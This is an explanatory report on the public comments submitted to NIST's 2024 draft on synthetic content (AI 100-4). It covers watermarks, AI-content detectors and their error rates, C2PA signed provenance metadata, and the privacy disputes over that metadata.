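# Public comments on NIST's 2024 draft report on synthetic content (AI 100-4)

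## The April 2024 draft and who commented on it

On 29 April 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency for measurement and technical standards, released a draft report called NIST AI 100-4. It covers technical ways to establish where digital content came from and whether AI made it. Companies, trade groups, charities, researchers and private individuals had until 2 June to comment. Several of them sell the tools the draft describes.

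### The order behind the draft

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI, on 30 October 2023. Under section 4.5(a), which the Federal Register (2023) printed two days later, the Secretary of Commerce had 240 days to send a report to two officials: the national security adviser and the director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies. The report had to identify existing standards, tools and practices, and possible new ones, for six purposes:

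- authenticating content and tracking its provenance, meaning its origin and the history of changes made to it
- labelling synthetic content, for instance with watermarks
- detecting synthetic content
- stopping AI generators from making child sexual abuse material (CSAM), or intimate images of real people who have not consented (non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII)
- testing the software that does these jobs
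- auditing and maintaining synthetic content

The Commerce Department was then to turn the report into guidance within 180 days. After that, the budget office would tell agencies how to label and authenticate the content they publish, and the council that writes federal purchasing rules would consider amending those rules. All of these duties fell on the government. The Trump administration later rescinded the order, as the law firm Paul Hastings noted in *White House Releases AI Action Plan*.

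NIST's job was to supply material for the Secretary's report, and it consulted the public twice. In the first consultation, a request for information dated 21 December 2023, NIST (2023) asked how well labels survive manipulation, how bad actors get round them, whether small organisations can afford them, and what changes when anyone can download a model's weights. Replies were due by 2 February 2024, and the April draft drew on them.

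NIST released the draft together with three others, which covered generative AI risks, secure software development and international standards. The same day it announced the GenAI Challenge, a series of tests for telling human content from AI content (NIST, 2024). The formal notice for all four drafts (NIST, 2024) appeared on 7 May and kept the 2 June deadline, so anyone who learned of the consultation from the notice had less than four weeks to comment. The government was short of time too, since the Secretary's 240 days, counted from the signing of the order, ran out on 26 June.

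Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Miller (2024), in *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order*, that NIST was badly short of money and staff. She thought the synthetic content draft was useful as a compendium of the methods people were trying, with the strengths and weaknesses of each. She also considered it a strength that NIST had identified research opportunities and had not prescribed solutions.

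The approaches in both the draft and the final version are voluntary. NIST announced the final version on 20 November 2024, according to DataGuidance's *AI Safety Institute publishes NIST AI 100-4 on Transparency and Synthetic Content* (2024). NIST cannot make a company watermark its pictures or a platform run a detector, but commenters could hope to influence the official account of which techniques exist and how far to trust them.

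### What NIST meant by synthetic content

NIST's draft, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), defines synthetic content as images, video, audio and text that algorithms, including AI, have generated or "significantly altered". The wording comes from the executive order, with "altered" in place of "modified". The definition is broad and could cover a photograph heavily reworked with ordinary editing software, even if no generative AI was involved.

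The order and the draft differ more on watermarking. The order defines it as embedding information in outputs created by AI. The draft's description covers any content, so a news agency that marks its genuine photographs is also watermarking. The broader description matters because NIST treated provenance as a way to verify real content as well as identify synthetic content.

### The map of techniques

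NIST divided the field into provenance tracking, which records where content came from, and detection, which examines existing content to judge whether it is synthetic.

The simplest safeguard for an AI-generated picture posted on a social platform is a notice that people can see, such as a caption reading "made with AI" or a logo across the picture. NIST called this direct disclosure. Indirect disclosure relies on marks that people need software to read.

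**Watermarks** can be overt, like the logo, or covert. To add a covert watermark, the company behind the generator changes the picture in a way that viewers do not notice but a matching detector can pick up. One old method replaces the last binary digit of selected pixels' colour values with pieces of a hidden message, which shifts the shade too little for anyone to see. A newer method suits diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture. The developer plants a pattern in the starting noise, and someone who has the model can later recover it from the finished image.

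Text has no pixels to alter, so a text watermark changes the choice of words instead. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a hash function, which turns an input into a number that looks random, sorts the candidate tokens into a "green" list and a "red" list. The model then favours green tokens. If the green list always holds half the vocabulary, ordinary prose should be about half green, while watermarked prose contains noticeably more. A detector that knows the sorting rule measures the excess, so its result is a statistical judgement. Both watermarks and their detectors make errors, and the commenters disputed how large those errors are.

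**Metadata** is information about a file, such as the time, place, device, author and editing history. It can sit inside the file or in a separate record. The generator might write "created by AI" into the flood picture's metadata. But anyone can change such an entry, and platforms often strip metadata from uploaded files, partly to protect privacy.

A digital signature makes tampering detectable. The signer computes it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the information and whether it has changed since. For example, a newspaper could sign the record attached to its own real photograph of a flood. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry-led group, publishes a specification for signed provenance metadata.

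NIST's draft discussed digital fingerprints alongside metadata. Software computes a short code from an image, without adding anything to it, and looks for that code in a database, which may hold the image's provenance record. Technology companies already share such databases to recognise known terrorist material without sharing the material itself.

Detection, in NIST's scheme, comes in these forms:

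- **Reading marks.** The platform's software looks for a watermark or provenance metadata in the flood picture. If the generator never added a mark, or someone removed it, there is nothing to find.
- **Content-based detection.** A classifier trained on real and synthetic images searches the picture for traces of generation, such as odd regularities among the pixels. It needs no cooperation from whoever made the image.
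- **Human-assisted detection.** A moderator or forensic analyst works alongside the software, perhaps noticing that the shop signs are gibberish, and corrects the tool where it goes wrong.

In the pages on text, NIST listed perplexity estimation as a method of provenance tracking, but by NIST's own definitions it belongs with content-based detection. Perplexity measures how hard a passage is for a language model to predict, and estimating it requires no mark or record of origin.

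The draft also had a chapter on child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, where the tools are mostly different: filtering training data, blocking prompts, checking outputs, and matching images against fingerprints of known abuse material. NIST reasoned that disinformation does harm by spreading, whereas an abusive image of a real person does harm as soon as it exists. Labeling the image as AI-generated comes too late to prevent that harm.

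### "No perfect solution"

NIST wrote in the draft's summary that there was "no perfect solution" to public distrust and the harms of digital content, and that no technique was comprehensive on its own. It said the value of each technique depended on the use and on how well people implemented it. NIST expected that organisations would need to combine several methods for high-stakes work such as election security or abuse investigations.

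The draft also warned that transparency can backfire. A genuine photograph with accurate provenance data can still mislead if someone posts it with a false caption, and the data may make the caption more convincing. NIST thought detectors were better suited to analysts, platforms and specialist organisations than to the general public, who may struggle to interpret the results.

At the front of the draft NIST asked for views on the completeness and clarity of the whole, and on seven matters in particular:

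1. the current approaches it had outlined, and the diagram that sorted them
2. whether the sections headed "Additional Issues for Consideration" dealt adequately with technical and social concerns, and whether those concerns suited future work on standards
3. whether the report covered the whole technical field
4. the state of the art in provenance tracking, including watermarking techniques it had missed, and uses for them
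5. methods of testing, evaluation and auditing, with further literature
6. technical measures against synthetic CSAM and NCII beyond those in the draft, and evidence on how well they work, in open models as well as closed ones
7. the possible development of standards and techniques

NIST invited additions to the draft in most of these questions, but did not ask whether anyone should be required to use watermarks. The fourth question in particular allowed companies selling watermarks to describe them, so submissions that did this were answering NIST's question.

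### Who replied

NIST published a list of the 48 comments on this draft, which names the sender of all but one. The unnamed comment, dated 2 June, comes directly after Georgetown University's in the roughly alphabetical list, which suggests that the sender's name begins with G. Two comments arrived the day after the draft came out, and 28 arrived on the last permitted day.

Six submitters make, sell or promote the tools the draft discusses. Verance and Digimarc (apparently misspelled as "Digimark" in NIST's list) sell watermarking. Pindrop sells software that detects synthetic voices, and Truepic sells provenance tools for photographs and video. Adobe builds signed provenance records into its products. C2PA also sent comments.

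These six are not fully independent of one another. In the Copyright Society's *Copyright and Tech Paper Trail* (2025), Leonard Rosenthol, a senior architect at Adobe, described chairing C2PA. In October 2024 Adobe (2024) announced a web app that combines signed metadata with invisible watermarks and fingerprints. Adobe and Digimarc have since demonstrated a browser extension that reads both companies' watermarks and fetches C2PA records, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials*. Agreement between Adobe, Digimarc and C2PA on the merits of such a combination is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three unrelated organizations.

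Digimarc, which called itself "the pioneer and global leader in digital watermarking" (Digimarc, 2024), also had a stake in NIST's wider role. In February 2024 it announced that it had joined NIST's AI safety consortium, along with more than 200 other organisations. Its chief executive, Riley McCormack, praised Biden's order for giving NIST a part in developing watermark standards. In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, McCormack wanted the whole US market to adhere to such standards, which would bring more customers to companies that sell watermarks.

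Verance (2024) was open about its business, and its submission reflected both expertise and commercial interest. The company asked NIST to discuss watermarks that carry no label themselves but point to a metadata record in a database. It also pointed out, correctly, that the draft's passage on watermarking cited only two parts of a broadcasting standard, A/334 and A/335, and left out A/336, which covers retrieving those records. Correcting the omission would also have benefited Verance, whose television platform supports the same family of standards.

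Eight rows are comments from trade associations and other industry bodies, including the software group BSA, the Cloud Security Alliance and three music organisations that filed jointly and had also answered the earlier request for information. Software firms may have to pay for labelling systems, while record companies want to know when someone has imitated their artists. M3AAWG, which works against online abuse and has more than 200 institutional members, wrote from the point of view of security specialists. Eight companies also commented, including Intel, Infosys and Lockheed Martin.

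A dozen of the comments came from policy groups and research organisations. These include the privacy and civil liberties groups that drove much of the argument over metadata: the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) and the World Privacy Forum (2024). Partnership on AI (2024) is a nonprofit, but its hundred or more partner organisations include companies as well as academics, charities and media. Georgetown's *Formal Response* lists the university's computer science department and its Massive Data Institute as authors. RAND, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI also commented.

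Thorn, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and PlanUSA work on child protection or sexual exploitation. Thorn is a nonprofit, but it too supplies detection software, which finds abuse images. Seven people wrote under their own names, including the computer scientists Alistair Knott and Daniel Kang. The last four rows list Invest India (which promotes investment in India), Civic Hacker, the Spring Institute and the unnamed sender.

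The number of rows is a poor measure of how much attention the draft received, because some comments also covered other drafts. EPIC (2024) commented on three of the four drafts at once, and BSA (2024) made recommendations on each publication. Garcia (2024), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, covered two drafts and focused mainly on the one about generative AI risks. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Comment on NIST AI 100-4* (2024) is about this draft alone.

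The official docket, NIST-2024-0001, is not a reliable count of comments on this draft either, because the drafts shared it. The Software & Information Industry Association filed there, but its comment (SIIA, 2024) focused on two other drafts and is not on NIST's list for this one. In its notice, NIST refused confidential submissions and promised to post every relevant comment that arrived on time. Many commenters also posted their comments on their own websites, and Verance included the full text of its comment in a press release.

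## Do watermarks and detectors work? The draft's claims and the replies

A good watermark almost never turns up by accident in unmarked material, but editing can weaken it, and many generators never add one. A content-based detector can examine any material, but it mistakes authentic material for synthetic far more often than a watermark check does. The comments on reliability addressed the weaknesses of both methods, and one watermarking company argued that forged watermarks were more dangerous than missing ones.

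### How a text watermark works

NIST's main example of a text watermark was the scheme of green and red lists. In a simplified version, each token is a whole word, and a hash function produces the lists from the previous word and a secret key. The same word and key always produce the same lists, so a detector with the key can rebuild them from the passage alone and count the green words. The model favours green words but can still pick a red one when the sentence needs it.

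The detector then works out whether the count is too high to be luck. If T is the number of words, g the number of green ones and γ (gamma) the share of the vocabulary on the green list, the score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is how many more green words the text has than chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the usual size of a chance fluctuation.

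In a 200-word passage with half the vocabulary on the green list, chance alone would give about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 130 gives a z-score of about 4.2, which fewer than one unmarked passage in 50,000 would reach. If someone rewords the passage and the count falls to 110, the z-score drops to about 1.4. Roughly one unmarked passage in ten would score that high by chance, so the score is too weak to justify an accusation.

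The reworded passage still carries a weaker mark, which would be easier to detect in a longer text. With the same 55% share of green in 1,600 words, z would be 4. Even a stronger mark is hard to detect in a short text. A 40-word post that is 65% green, like the original passage, scores only 1.9. Factual answers can also be hard to mark because there may be only one correct word. If that word is red, the model must either use it and weaken the mark or get the answer wrong. The formula also treats every word as a separate draw, so repeating one phrase many times can make the score misleading.

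NIST called text by far the hardest medium for maintaining provenance and wrote that paraphrasing by people or machines could defeat or weaken a watermark.

Images offer more room for a watermark, because a program can alter thousands of pixels slightly without anyone noticing. An older method changes the last binary digit of selected pixels. It is easy to apply, but compression and cropping damage the watermark. Other methods alter the balance of coarse and fine detail across the picture. NIST listed cropping, scaling and rotation as their weak points.

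All of these methods face a trade-off between robustness, capacity (how much information the mark holds) and distortion. Suppose a picture has 10,000 places where a change would go unnoticed. A one-bit message, meaning only "this system made it", can be repeated in all of them, and a detector can still read it after most of the copies are destroyed. A 100-bit message giving the owner and the date leaves only 100 places for each bit, so it survives less damage. The designer can compensate by making each change stronger, but only until people begin to see the changes.

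### Removal, forgery and secret keys

NIST wrote that researchers had tampered with many covert watermarks, sometimes without knowing how the marks worked, and had shown how to evade or forge current ones. It judged attacks on more robust kinds, such as "watermarks that are cryptographically applied", to be "difficult to execute by comparison".

This exception is reasonable for forging a watermark but too generous for removing one. In the text scheme, cryptography hides the lists, so a forger without the key cannot tell which words are green and cannot easily write a passage that scores 4.2. Someone who only wants to remove the mark doesn't need the lists, because ordinary rewording pulls the count of green words back towards half. In the worked example, the score fell to 1.4 while the key stayed secret. Elsewhere in the draft, NIST reported early research in which people removed or altered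 even robust image watermarks. But "by comparison" is a modest claim, and NIST also cited initial work on image watermarks built to withstand the best attacks then known.

A secret key is also little help when the user controls the software. NIST explained that most watermarking runs as separate code around the model, so anyone with the source code can switch it off without retraining the model. If developers have trained the model itself to add the watermark, a limited amount of further training may undo this.

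Digimarc's chief executive, McCormack, argued in the statement on Senator Schumer's website that watermarks should carry information only in encrypted form and that nobody should build them with open-source technology, because bad actors could exploit it. NIST saw problems with both closed and open systems. If one organisation holds the keys, everyone must trust it, and it may become a bottleneck. Sharing the keys widely lets a bad actor apply the mark at will, or keep generating outputs until one evades the detector. Closed systems are also harder for outsiders to test, so a seller's claims about robustness are harder to check.

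Verance accepted that watermarks could be removed but argued that forgery mattered more. The company imagined a future in which trustworthy sources routinely mark what they publish, much as websites now show a lock icon in the browser, and viewers are wary of anything unmarked. Removing a mark would then only make content look suspicious, while a forged mark could make disinformation look like the work of a trusted newsroom. Verance complained that the draft never defined "tampering" and that all the research it cited on watermark security concerned removal. The draft did warn, however, that malicious actors might forge trusted watermarks or put their own on misleading content.

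Verance's ranking of forgery as a worse threat than removal depends on marks becoming common on genuine content. NIST described adoption as low even for images, the medium where provenance tools are most developed. As long as most genuine photographs carry no mark, a fake without one looks normal. The ranking also depends on what the mark means. Forgery is the serious threat if the mark means "this newspaper published the picture", but removal is the obvious attack if it means "AI made this". Forgery can still do harm in the second case, by making a genuine photograph of an atrocity look synthetic. Verance sells watermarks, so it benefits from treating removal as the lesser problem, but its point about forgery has since gained support.

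Researchers writing on AIhub found that making a text watermark more robust can help forgers. In what they called piggyback spoofing, someone changes the meaning of a marked text while leaving the mark intact. If someone adds the word "not" to one sentence of the 200-word passage, at worst the new word is red and the word after it turns from green to red, leaving 129 green words out of 201. The score is still 4.0, so the detector would attribute the altered statement to the AI company's model, which never produced it. A more fragile watermark would break under such an edit, but also under innocent ones. A surviving text watermark therefore doesn't prove that the wording is original.

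Partnership on AI asked NIST to encourage measurement of how much real-world content carries doctored watermarks or false provenance labels, and to develop a benchmark for monitoring them. Such figures would help settle the dispute over Verance's ranking. Laboratory attacks cannot settle it because they don't show how often forgery happens outside the laboratory.

Security specialists were the least impressed by the available tools. M3AAWG's *Comments of the Messaging Malware Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group* described the draft as mainly a discussion of "stop-gap measures" that could not adequately reduce the risk. The group suggested that, for now, a single cryptographic mechanism might protect the integrity of both a file's content and its metadata. But cryptographic checks react to the smallest change, as NIST noted of hashes, so a check on the exact file would fail as soon as a platform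 compressed the image. Robust watermarks are designed to survive that kind of handling.

### What the detector figures mean

For content-based detectors, NIST gathered results from published studies:

| Material | Accuracy | Other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Images, before further processing | 52–76% | AUC 75–93% |
| Images after compression or resizing | 50–62% | AUC 53–91% |
| Video | 62–99% | AUC 82–98% |
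| Audio | 50–99% | Equal error rate 0.43–42.5% |

Accuracy is the share of all items that the detector classifies correctly. On a test set half authentic and half synthetic, random guessing would score about 50%. NIST wrote that performance on unprocessed images "remains high", but that description doesn't fit the low end of the range, which is 52%.

The detectors score better on AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC equals the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen synthetic picture a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen authentic one. A detector can rank pictures well and still have poor accuracy if its cut-off is badly set, for instance so high that it labels nearly every picture authentic. Moving the cut-off helps, but the operator needs labelled examples that resemble the pictures the detector will check. The equal error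 rate, used for audio, is the error rate at the cut-off where the false-alarm rate equals the miss rate.

These ranges combine different methods and test sets, so the table does not show that fake video is easier to spot than fake images. The spread within each medium is more informative. According to NIST, a detector trained on one generator's images recognises that generator's work fairly easily but does not generalise well to others. One audio method had a very low error rate on speech generated from text but did poorly on recordings altered to imitate another speaker. NIST gave no overall range for text. It called the existing methods a work in progress and noted that schools relying on inaccurate detectors had wrongly accused students of cheating.

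Even a much better detector can produce mostly false alarms when synthetic content is rare. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 items, of which 100 (1%) are synthetic. Its detector catches 90% of the synthetic items and wrongly flags 5% of the authentic ones. It flags 90 synthetic items and 495 authentic ones, so about 85% of its flags are wrong. Its accuracy is still almost 95%, but a detector that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99%.

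If half the items were synthetic, the same detector would produce 4,500 correct flags and 250 false ones. A detector can therefore be useful to a forensic analyst who receives only suspicious files, even if it would produce too many false flags on a social network.

By contrast, with a cut-off of 4 and passages of 200 words, the text watermark detector would wrongly flag fewer than one of the 9,900 authentic items on average. But if only 40 of the 100 synthetic items came from generators that add the watermark, it could find at most those 40.

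The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) warned that error rates "could balloon" once many platforms used these tools, with authentic content mislabelled and synthetic content missed. Greater volume alone would increase the number of errors but not the rate. Going from 10,000 items to a million, for example, would raise the number of false flags from 495 to 49,500. The rate can also rise, because large platforms receive files that come from many generators and have been compressed repeatedly, and NIST reported worse results under those conditions. Separate watermarks for each AI company can raise it further, since a platform may then need to run several detectors. Ten independent detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, would together wrongly flag nearly 10% of authentic items.

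The best reply to CDT is that nobody has to act on one flag alone. If the platform ran its 585 flagged items through a second detector with the same error rates, about 81 synthetic and 25 authentic items would remain, and about three-quarters of the remaining flags would be correct. NIST recommended combining methods for high-stakes uses. But these figures hold only if the two detectors' errors are unrelated, and classifiers trained on similar data often misclassify the same items. A human reviewer or a provenance record may be a better second check.

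CDT also feared that the tools would exclude people who do not speak English or, worse, disproportionately label their speech as synthetic. NIST had already written that developers designed most text detectors for English and that most research on fake voices used English. CDT called for training and test data that represent different skin tones and genders. Better data could reduce the disparity, though speakers of languages with few recordings would probably wait longest for improvements.

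CDT appears to have misread the draft on one point. It wrote that text watermarking was particularly ineffective for academic writing and languages other than English. But on the page CDT cited, NIST made that criticism of perplexity and burstiness (how much sentences vary in length and structure). NIST had made the mistake easy by listing both measures among the ways to track provenance. The difference matters to people falsely accused of using AI. A student writing in a second language may choose common words and regular sentences, which a perplexity test can mistake for machine writing. A watermark test checks only whether the words match a secret list, and there is no general reason a plain style would produce a match.

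### Later tests on speech and text

Tests of audio watermarks support the pessimists on removal. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* attributes the weakness to existing systems adding a faint signal after the speech has been generated. This changes only low-level features of the recording, so transformations of the audio can disrupt the signal. *SoK*, a study of how robust audio watermarks are, includes removal tests with three voice conversion systems, which make a recording sound like another speaker. Accuracy ranged from 48.5% to 63.7%, and most results were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Voice conversion is a severe test because it largely rebuilds the recording, but an impersonator might well use it. McCormack had listed the ability to survive significant damage among the properties of a digital watermark, but many watermarks for speech lack it.

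Detectors of fake speech seem to do better, although much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them. In May 2024, Biometric Update's *Pindrop claims up to 99% accuracy detecting synthetic voice fraud* reported the company's figures. In a separate statement on Schumer's website, Pindrop's chief executive, Vijay Balasubramaniyan, put its accuracy at over 99% in general and 90% on fakes from generators new to the system. That gap matches NIST's concern about unfamiliar generators. Balasubramaniyan also cited an error rate of 4.04% in the 2019 edition of ASVspoof, an academic competition, but that result is now a poor guide. Podomos, which evaluates detectors, warned that one of the competition's 2019 test sets predates modern voice cloning and that detectors trained on it do not generalise to current threats.

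Podomos's own test gave more useful numbers because it reported both kinds of error. Biometric Update's May 2026 article *Aurigin AI shows top-tier audio deepfake detection accuracy in new benchmark* put Aurigin's false positive rate at 1.5% and its miss rate at 5%. If 100 of 10,000 recordings were fake, Aurigin would flag 95 of the fakes and about 149 genuine recordings. That is a large improvement on the earlier example, but most of the flags would still be wrong.

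Pindrop's results on Riva Magpie, an Nvidia voice generator, are harder to interpret. *Pindrop collaboration allows Nvidia to rein in zero-shot cloning feature* (Biometric Update, June 2025) reports that Pindrop detected over 90% of synthetic samples with "false accept rates below 1 percent". The article explains the second figure as a share of synthetic samples, but a detector that misses nearly a tenth of them cannot also accept fewer than one in a hundred. The figure may describe a different setting or kind of error. Without a clear false positive rate for genuine callers, a bank cannot estimate how many customers it would wrongly suspect.

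The World Privacy Forum had warned NIST of "a race to solutions" before anyone had properly tested the techniques. It wanted "meta measurement", meaning checks on the tests as well as the tools. The confusion over Pindrop's figures is a small example of why the tests need checking.

Watermarks can also interfere with detectors. If most of the fake recordings in a detector's training data carry a watermark and the genuine ones do not, the detector may learn to rely on the watermark instead of the voice. Resemble AI's *The Watermark Shortcut* describes a test for this in which the genuine recordings were watermarked and the fakes were not. The detector's equal error rate rose from 16.4% to 74.6%, worse than guessing. In a more realistic test, adding the PerTh watermark to genuine recordings raised a commercial detector's false positive rate from about 4% to 13%. Among 9,900 genuine recordings,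 that is roughly 1,290 false positives, up from about 400.

This complicates Verance's proposal to mark trustworthy content as well as synthetic content. A broadcaster that watermarked its real interviews could make them more likely to fail a deepfake check. To prevent this, detector companies would have to train their detectors on data in which a watermark doesn't predict whether a recording is fake, and do so before marking genuine audio became common.

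Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark under Fire*, wrote that gaps remain in what is known about text watermarks, including how well they resist attack, because there is no unified way to evaluate them. NIST ran a contest between text generators and detectors. Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, reported that detectors improved measurably over three rounds, but some AI models still fooled even advanced detectors. This fits the draft's description of a cat-and-mouse game, and it means a detector's score goes out of date as generators change.

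Users also need more than accuracy. In *Response to NIST’s AI Standards “Zero Drafts” Pilot Project* (2025), the human rights organisation WITNESS urged NIST to judge such tools on social as well as technical criteria, and offered its own benchmark for detectors. NIST had already made a related point about interpretability in the draft, where it said that people need to understand a result, including its uncertainty, well enough to know what to do with it. A journalist who receives a score of "87% synthetic" may take it as the probability that a video is fake. The base-rate example shows that this reading can be very wrong, because even when a detector catches 90% of fakes, most of the items it flags can still be genuine.

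## Signed metadata, privacy and labels: the dispute over provenance

A signature check on metadata either passes or fails, whereas detectors give a percentage. Nobody without the secret key has a realistic chance of faking a pass. But people can easily read too much into a pass, and the signed record may expose the person who made the picture. Some commenters wanted metadata to be harder to remove, while others thought this would endanger the people it describes.

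### One photograph, from camera to feed

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a phone that supports C2PA. The camera app records facts, which C2PA calls assertions, such as the time, place and device. It also runs the image data through a hash function to get a short code. Changing one pixel gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different picture with the same code.

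The app lists these codes in a claim and signs the claim with its secret key. Slightly simplified, if H is the hash function, x the image, and a₁ and a₂ two assertions, then

claim = (H(x), H(a₁), H(a₂))

signature = Sign(secret key, claim)

Checking software uses the public key to verify the signature, then computes the codes again. H(x) no longer matches if someone has painted a shark into the street, and the code for the time assertion no longer matches if someone has changed the time. M3AAWG suggested using one cryptographic mechanism for both content and metadata, which was therefore close to what C2PA already did. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which is usually stored inside the file.

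A public key alone doesn't identify its owner, so a body called a certificate authority vouches for the owner by issuing a certificate with the owner's name. C2PA maintains a Trust List of approved authorities that all its checking software must recognise. The certificate belongs to the app or device that made the claim, so on the flood picture it identifies the camera app. The photographer's name appears only if someone adds it.

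At the newspaper, an editor crops the picture and deletes the location to protect a family stranded on a roof. The editing software adds a second manifest with a new hash and records that something was removed. C2PA recommends adding manifests only at significant moments, such as creation or export, because signing takes time and long chains are harder to check. The history is therefore a summary, and its completeness depends on the editing software that writes it.

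When the newspaper posts the picture, the platform can check the latest manifest. The result may be any of these:

| Result of the check | What a viewer can conclude |
|---|---|
| Valid signature, authority on the Trust List | The named app or company signed this record, and nobody has changed the file since |
| Valid signature, authority not on the list | Someone signed the record, but the name on it may be invented |
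| The image no longer matches its hash | The image changed after signing, perhaps only through compression |
| No manifest | Nothing about where the picture came from |

Even when every check passes, the recorded facts may still be false. If the photographer points the phone at a monitor showing an AI-generated flood, the app signs the photograph and it passes every check. If the phone's clock is wrong, the app signs the wrong time. NIST's draft described related attacks, in which someone tricks a signer into signing the wrong document or alters the data just before the software computes the signature. Verance complained that NIST's discussion of metadata and fingerprints had not considered removal and forgery at all. The complaint was wrong about metadata, but the draft's passage on using fingerprints to find metadata described only the uses of fingerprints.

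Platforms often remove an image's C2PA manifest. The software engineer Sean Goedecke gives the example of an image sent as a Facebook message, which has lost its manifest by the time the recipient downloads it. The downloaded image then looks like any other file without a recorded history. To keep manifests, platforms would have to change how they process images and store tens or hundreds of extra kilobytes for each one. At 100 kilobytes each, the manifests for a billion images would take up 100 terabytes.

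NIST wrote that metadata tracking is comprehensive only if every tool that creates, modifies or publishes the content uses the same framework. Even if five services each preserve a picture's metadata 90% of the time, only about 59% of pictures will still have it after passing through all five.

### C2PA's defenders and Neal Krawetz

C2PA, Adobe and Truepic have all made their case outside their comments to NIST. C2PA (2025) describes its aim as worldwide, opt-in use of provenance tools. In a statement on Senator Schumer's website, Truepic's Mounir Ibrahim compared Content Credentials, the public name for C2PA records, to nutrition labels on food. Ibrahim also argued for signing at the moment of capture, which Truepic sells as a service. Early signing leaves less opportunity to alter the data beforehand, but it doesn't prevent a photographer from taking a signed photo of a synthetic image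 on a monitor.

Signed metadata works best when the signer has direct knowledge of the fact it signs. In a case study for Partnership on AI's *Synthetic Media Framework* (2024), Adobe reported that since 2022 it had attached Content Credentials to every image downloaded from Adobe Stock, to show that Adobe had licensed it. Adobe knows which images it has licensed, just as an AI company knows that its own model generated an image and a newspaper knows what it published. A camera maker does not directly know what was in front of the lens.

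The trade group BSA urged NIST to build on existing industry tools and to support research and policies that limit people's ability to remove metadata or watermarks. Such limits would help keep manifests from being stripped, but they would also make any false or sensitive information in them last longer.

C2PA's best-known critic is Neal Krawetz, a computer forensics specialist who writes the Hacker Factor blog and is not on NIST's list of submitters. In *C2PA and Untrusted Certificates*, Krawetz described creating his own root certificate, the one from which an authority issues all its others. He used it to issue signing certificates in other companies' names and attached them to pictures of clowns. This let him change the camera details, attribution, coordinates and time. He noted that Truepic had also created its own root certificate and used it to issue certificates for the BBC, Hugging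 Face and OpenAI. Krawetz objected that users had to rely on a separate list, supplied by the system's promoters, to know which certificates to trust, and compared this to a spam email with a link for checking that the email is genuine.

The Trust List deals with the clown pictures, provided the checking software applies it and shows the result clearly. Krawetz's certificates don't trace back to an approved authority, so the pictures belong in the second row of the table above. Web browsers also depend on lists of approved authorities, so needing one isn't a defect specific to C2PA. But the list lets C2PA, a group led by companies that use and sell these tools, decide which authorities count. The World Privacy Forum raised a similar concern about process, telling NIST that informal standards developed outside recognised standards bodies, and without their conflict-of-interest rules, should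 not become ready-made foundations for formal ones.

Krawetz's criticism of cameras is harder to answer. As Goedecke summarises it, someone with a camera development kit can easily trick a camera into treating a supplied image as one it has just taken. The camera then signs the image with its genuine key, and the Trust List doesn't help because the signer is on it. Better hardware can make the trick harder, but it can't stop someone from photographing an image on a screen.

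The Content Authenticity Initiative, which supports C2PA, agrees with critics that secure metadata or an invisible watermark alone may not be enough. Its *Durable Content Credentials* proposes combining signed metadata, a watermark and a fingerprint, so that software can find the record again after a screenshot has removed it. This addresses the removal of metadata but not its accuracy, since software could recover a false record in the same way.

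### Whose privacy?

The World Privacy Forum warned that metadata could reveal exactly when and where someone created or altered a file. Its examples extended beyond photographs to job applications, immigration forms and MRI scans. *WPF advises NIST regarding synthetic content and data governance*, the group's summary of its comment, called such traces "digital exhaust".

The group also considered it an oversight that the draft did not specifically address biometric data, such as face prints or iris scans, which provenance records could carry. It asked NIST to cite a March 2024 Office of Management and Budget memorandum that treats biometric systems as affecting people's rights. The memorandum governs federal agencies, so citing it would not have bound camera companies, but it would have given NIST existing safeguards to start from.

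NIST's draft relied mainly on consent as a safeguard, recommending that users opt in to metadata recording and decide what to remove. Adobe takes the same position, writing in its slides that creators' identity "should always be optional" (Adobe, 2024). The World Privacy Forum doubted that this could work, because a file keeps moving between companies and countries after its creator has made the choice. It suggested collecting less data and limiting what recipients may do with it, possibly with legal backing.

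Leaving out a name may not make a signer anonymous. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, explains that C2PA's X.509 certificates are inherently linkable because the authority that issued a certificate can always recognise it. Paquin's examples include a whistleblower who signs secret recordings with a corporate credential and wants to stay hidden from the employer that issued it. If a photographer signs family pictures and anonymous protest pictures with the same certificate, anyone who has both, not just the issuer, can connect them.

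Google tried to stop viewers from linking pictures taken on its Pixel 10 phones by comparing their certificates. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, describe a "private-by-design" way of managing certificates, in which the phone uses a fresh key and certificate for each picture. The design suits a camera app, which only needs to show that some genuine phone took the picture. It wouldn't suit Paquin's pseudonymous artist, who wants people to recognise that all the works come from one person without learning who that person is.

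The privacy groups also differed over how much good provenance could do. The Future of Privacy Forum was the most hopeful, pointing out that provenance tracking can protect privacy by strengthening control over access and making leaks easier to trace. If a hospital records every use of a patient's scan, for instance, the patient has a better chance of finding out who leaked it. But the hospital controls its own system, and nobody has that control over a photograph on the open web. The group acknowledged it was unclear how to reconcile shared metadata with a person's right to delete data, and wanted NIST to explore privacy-enhancing technologies.

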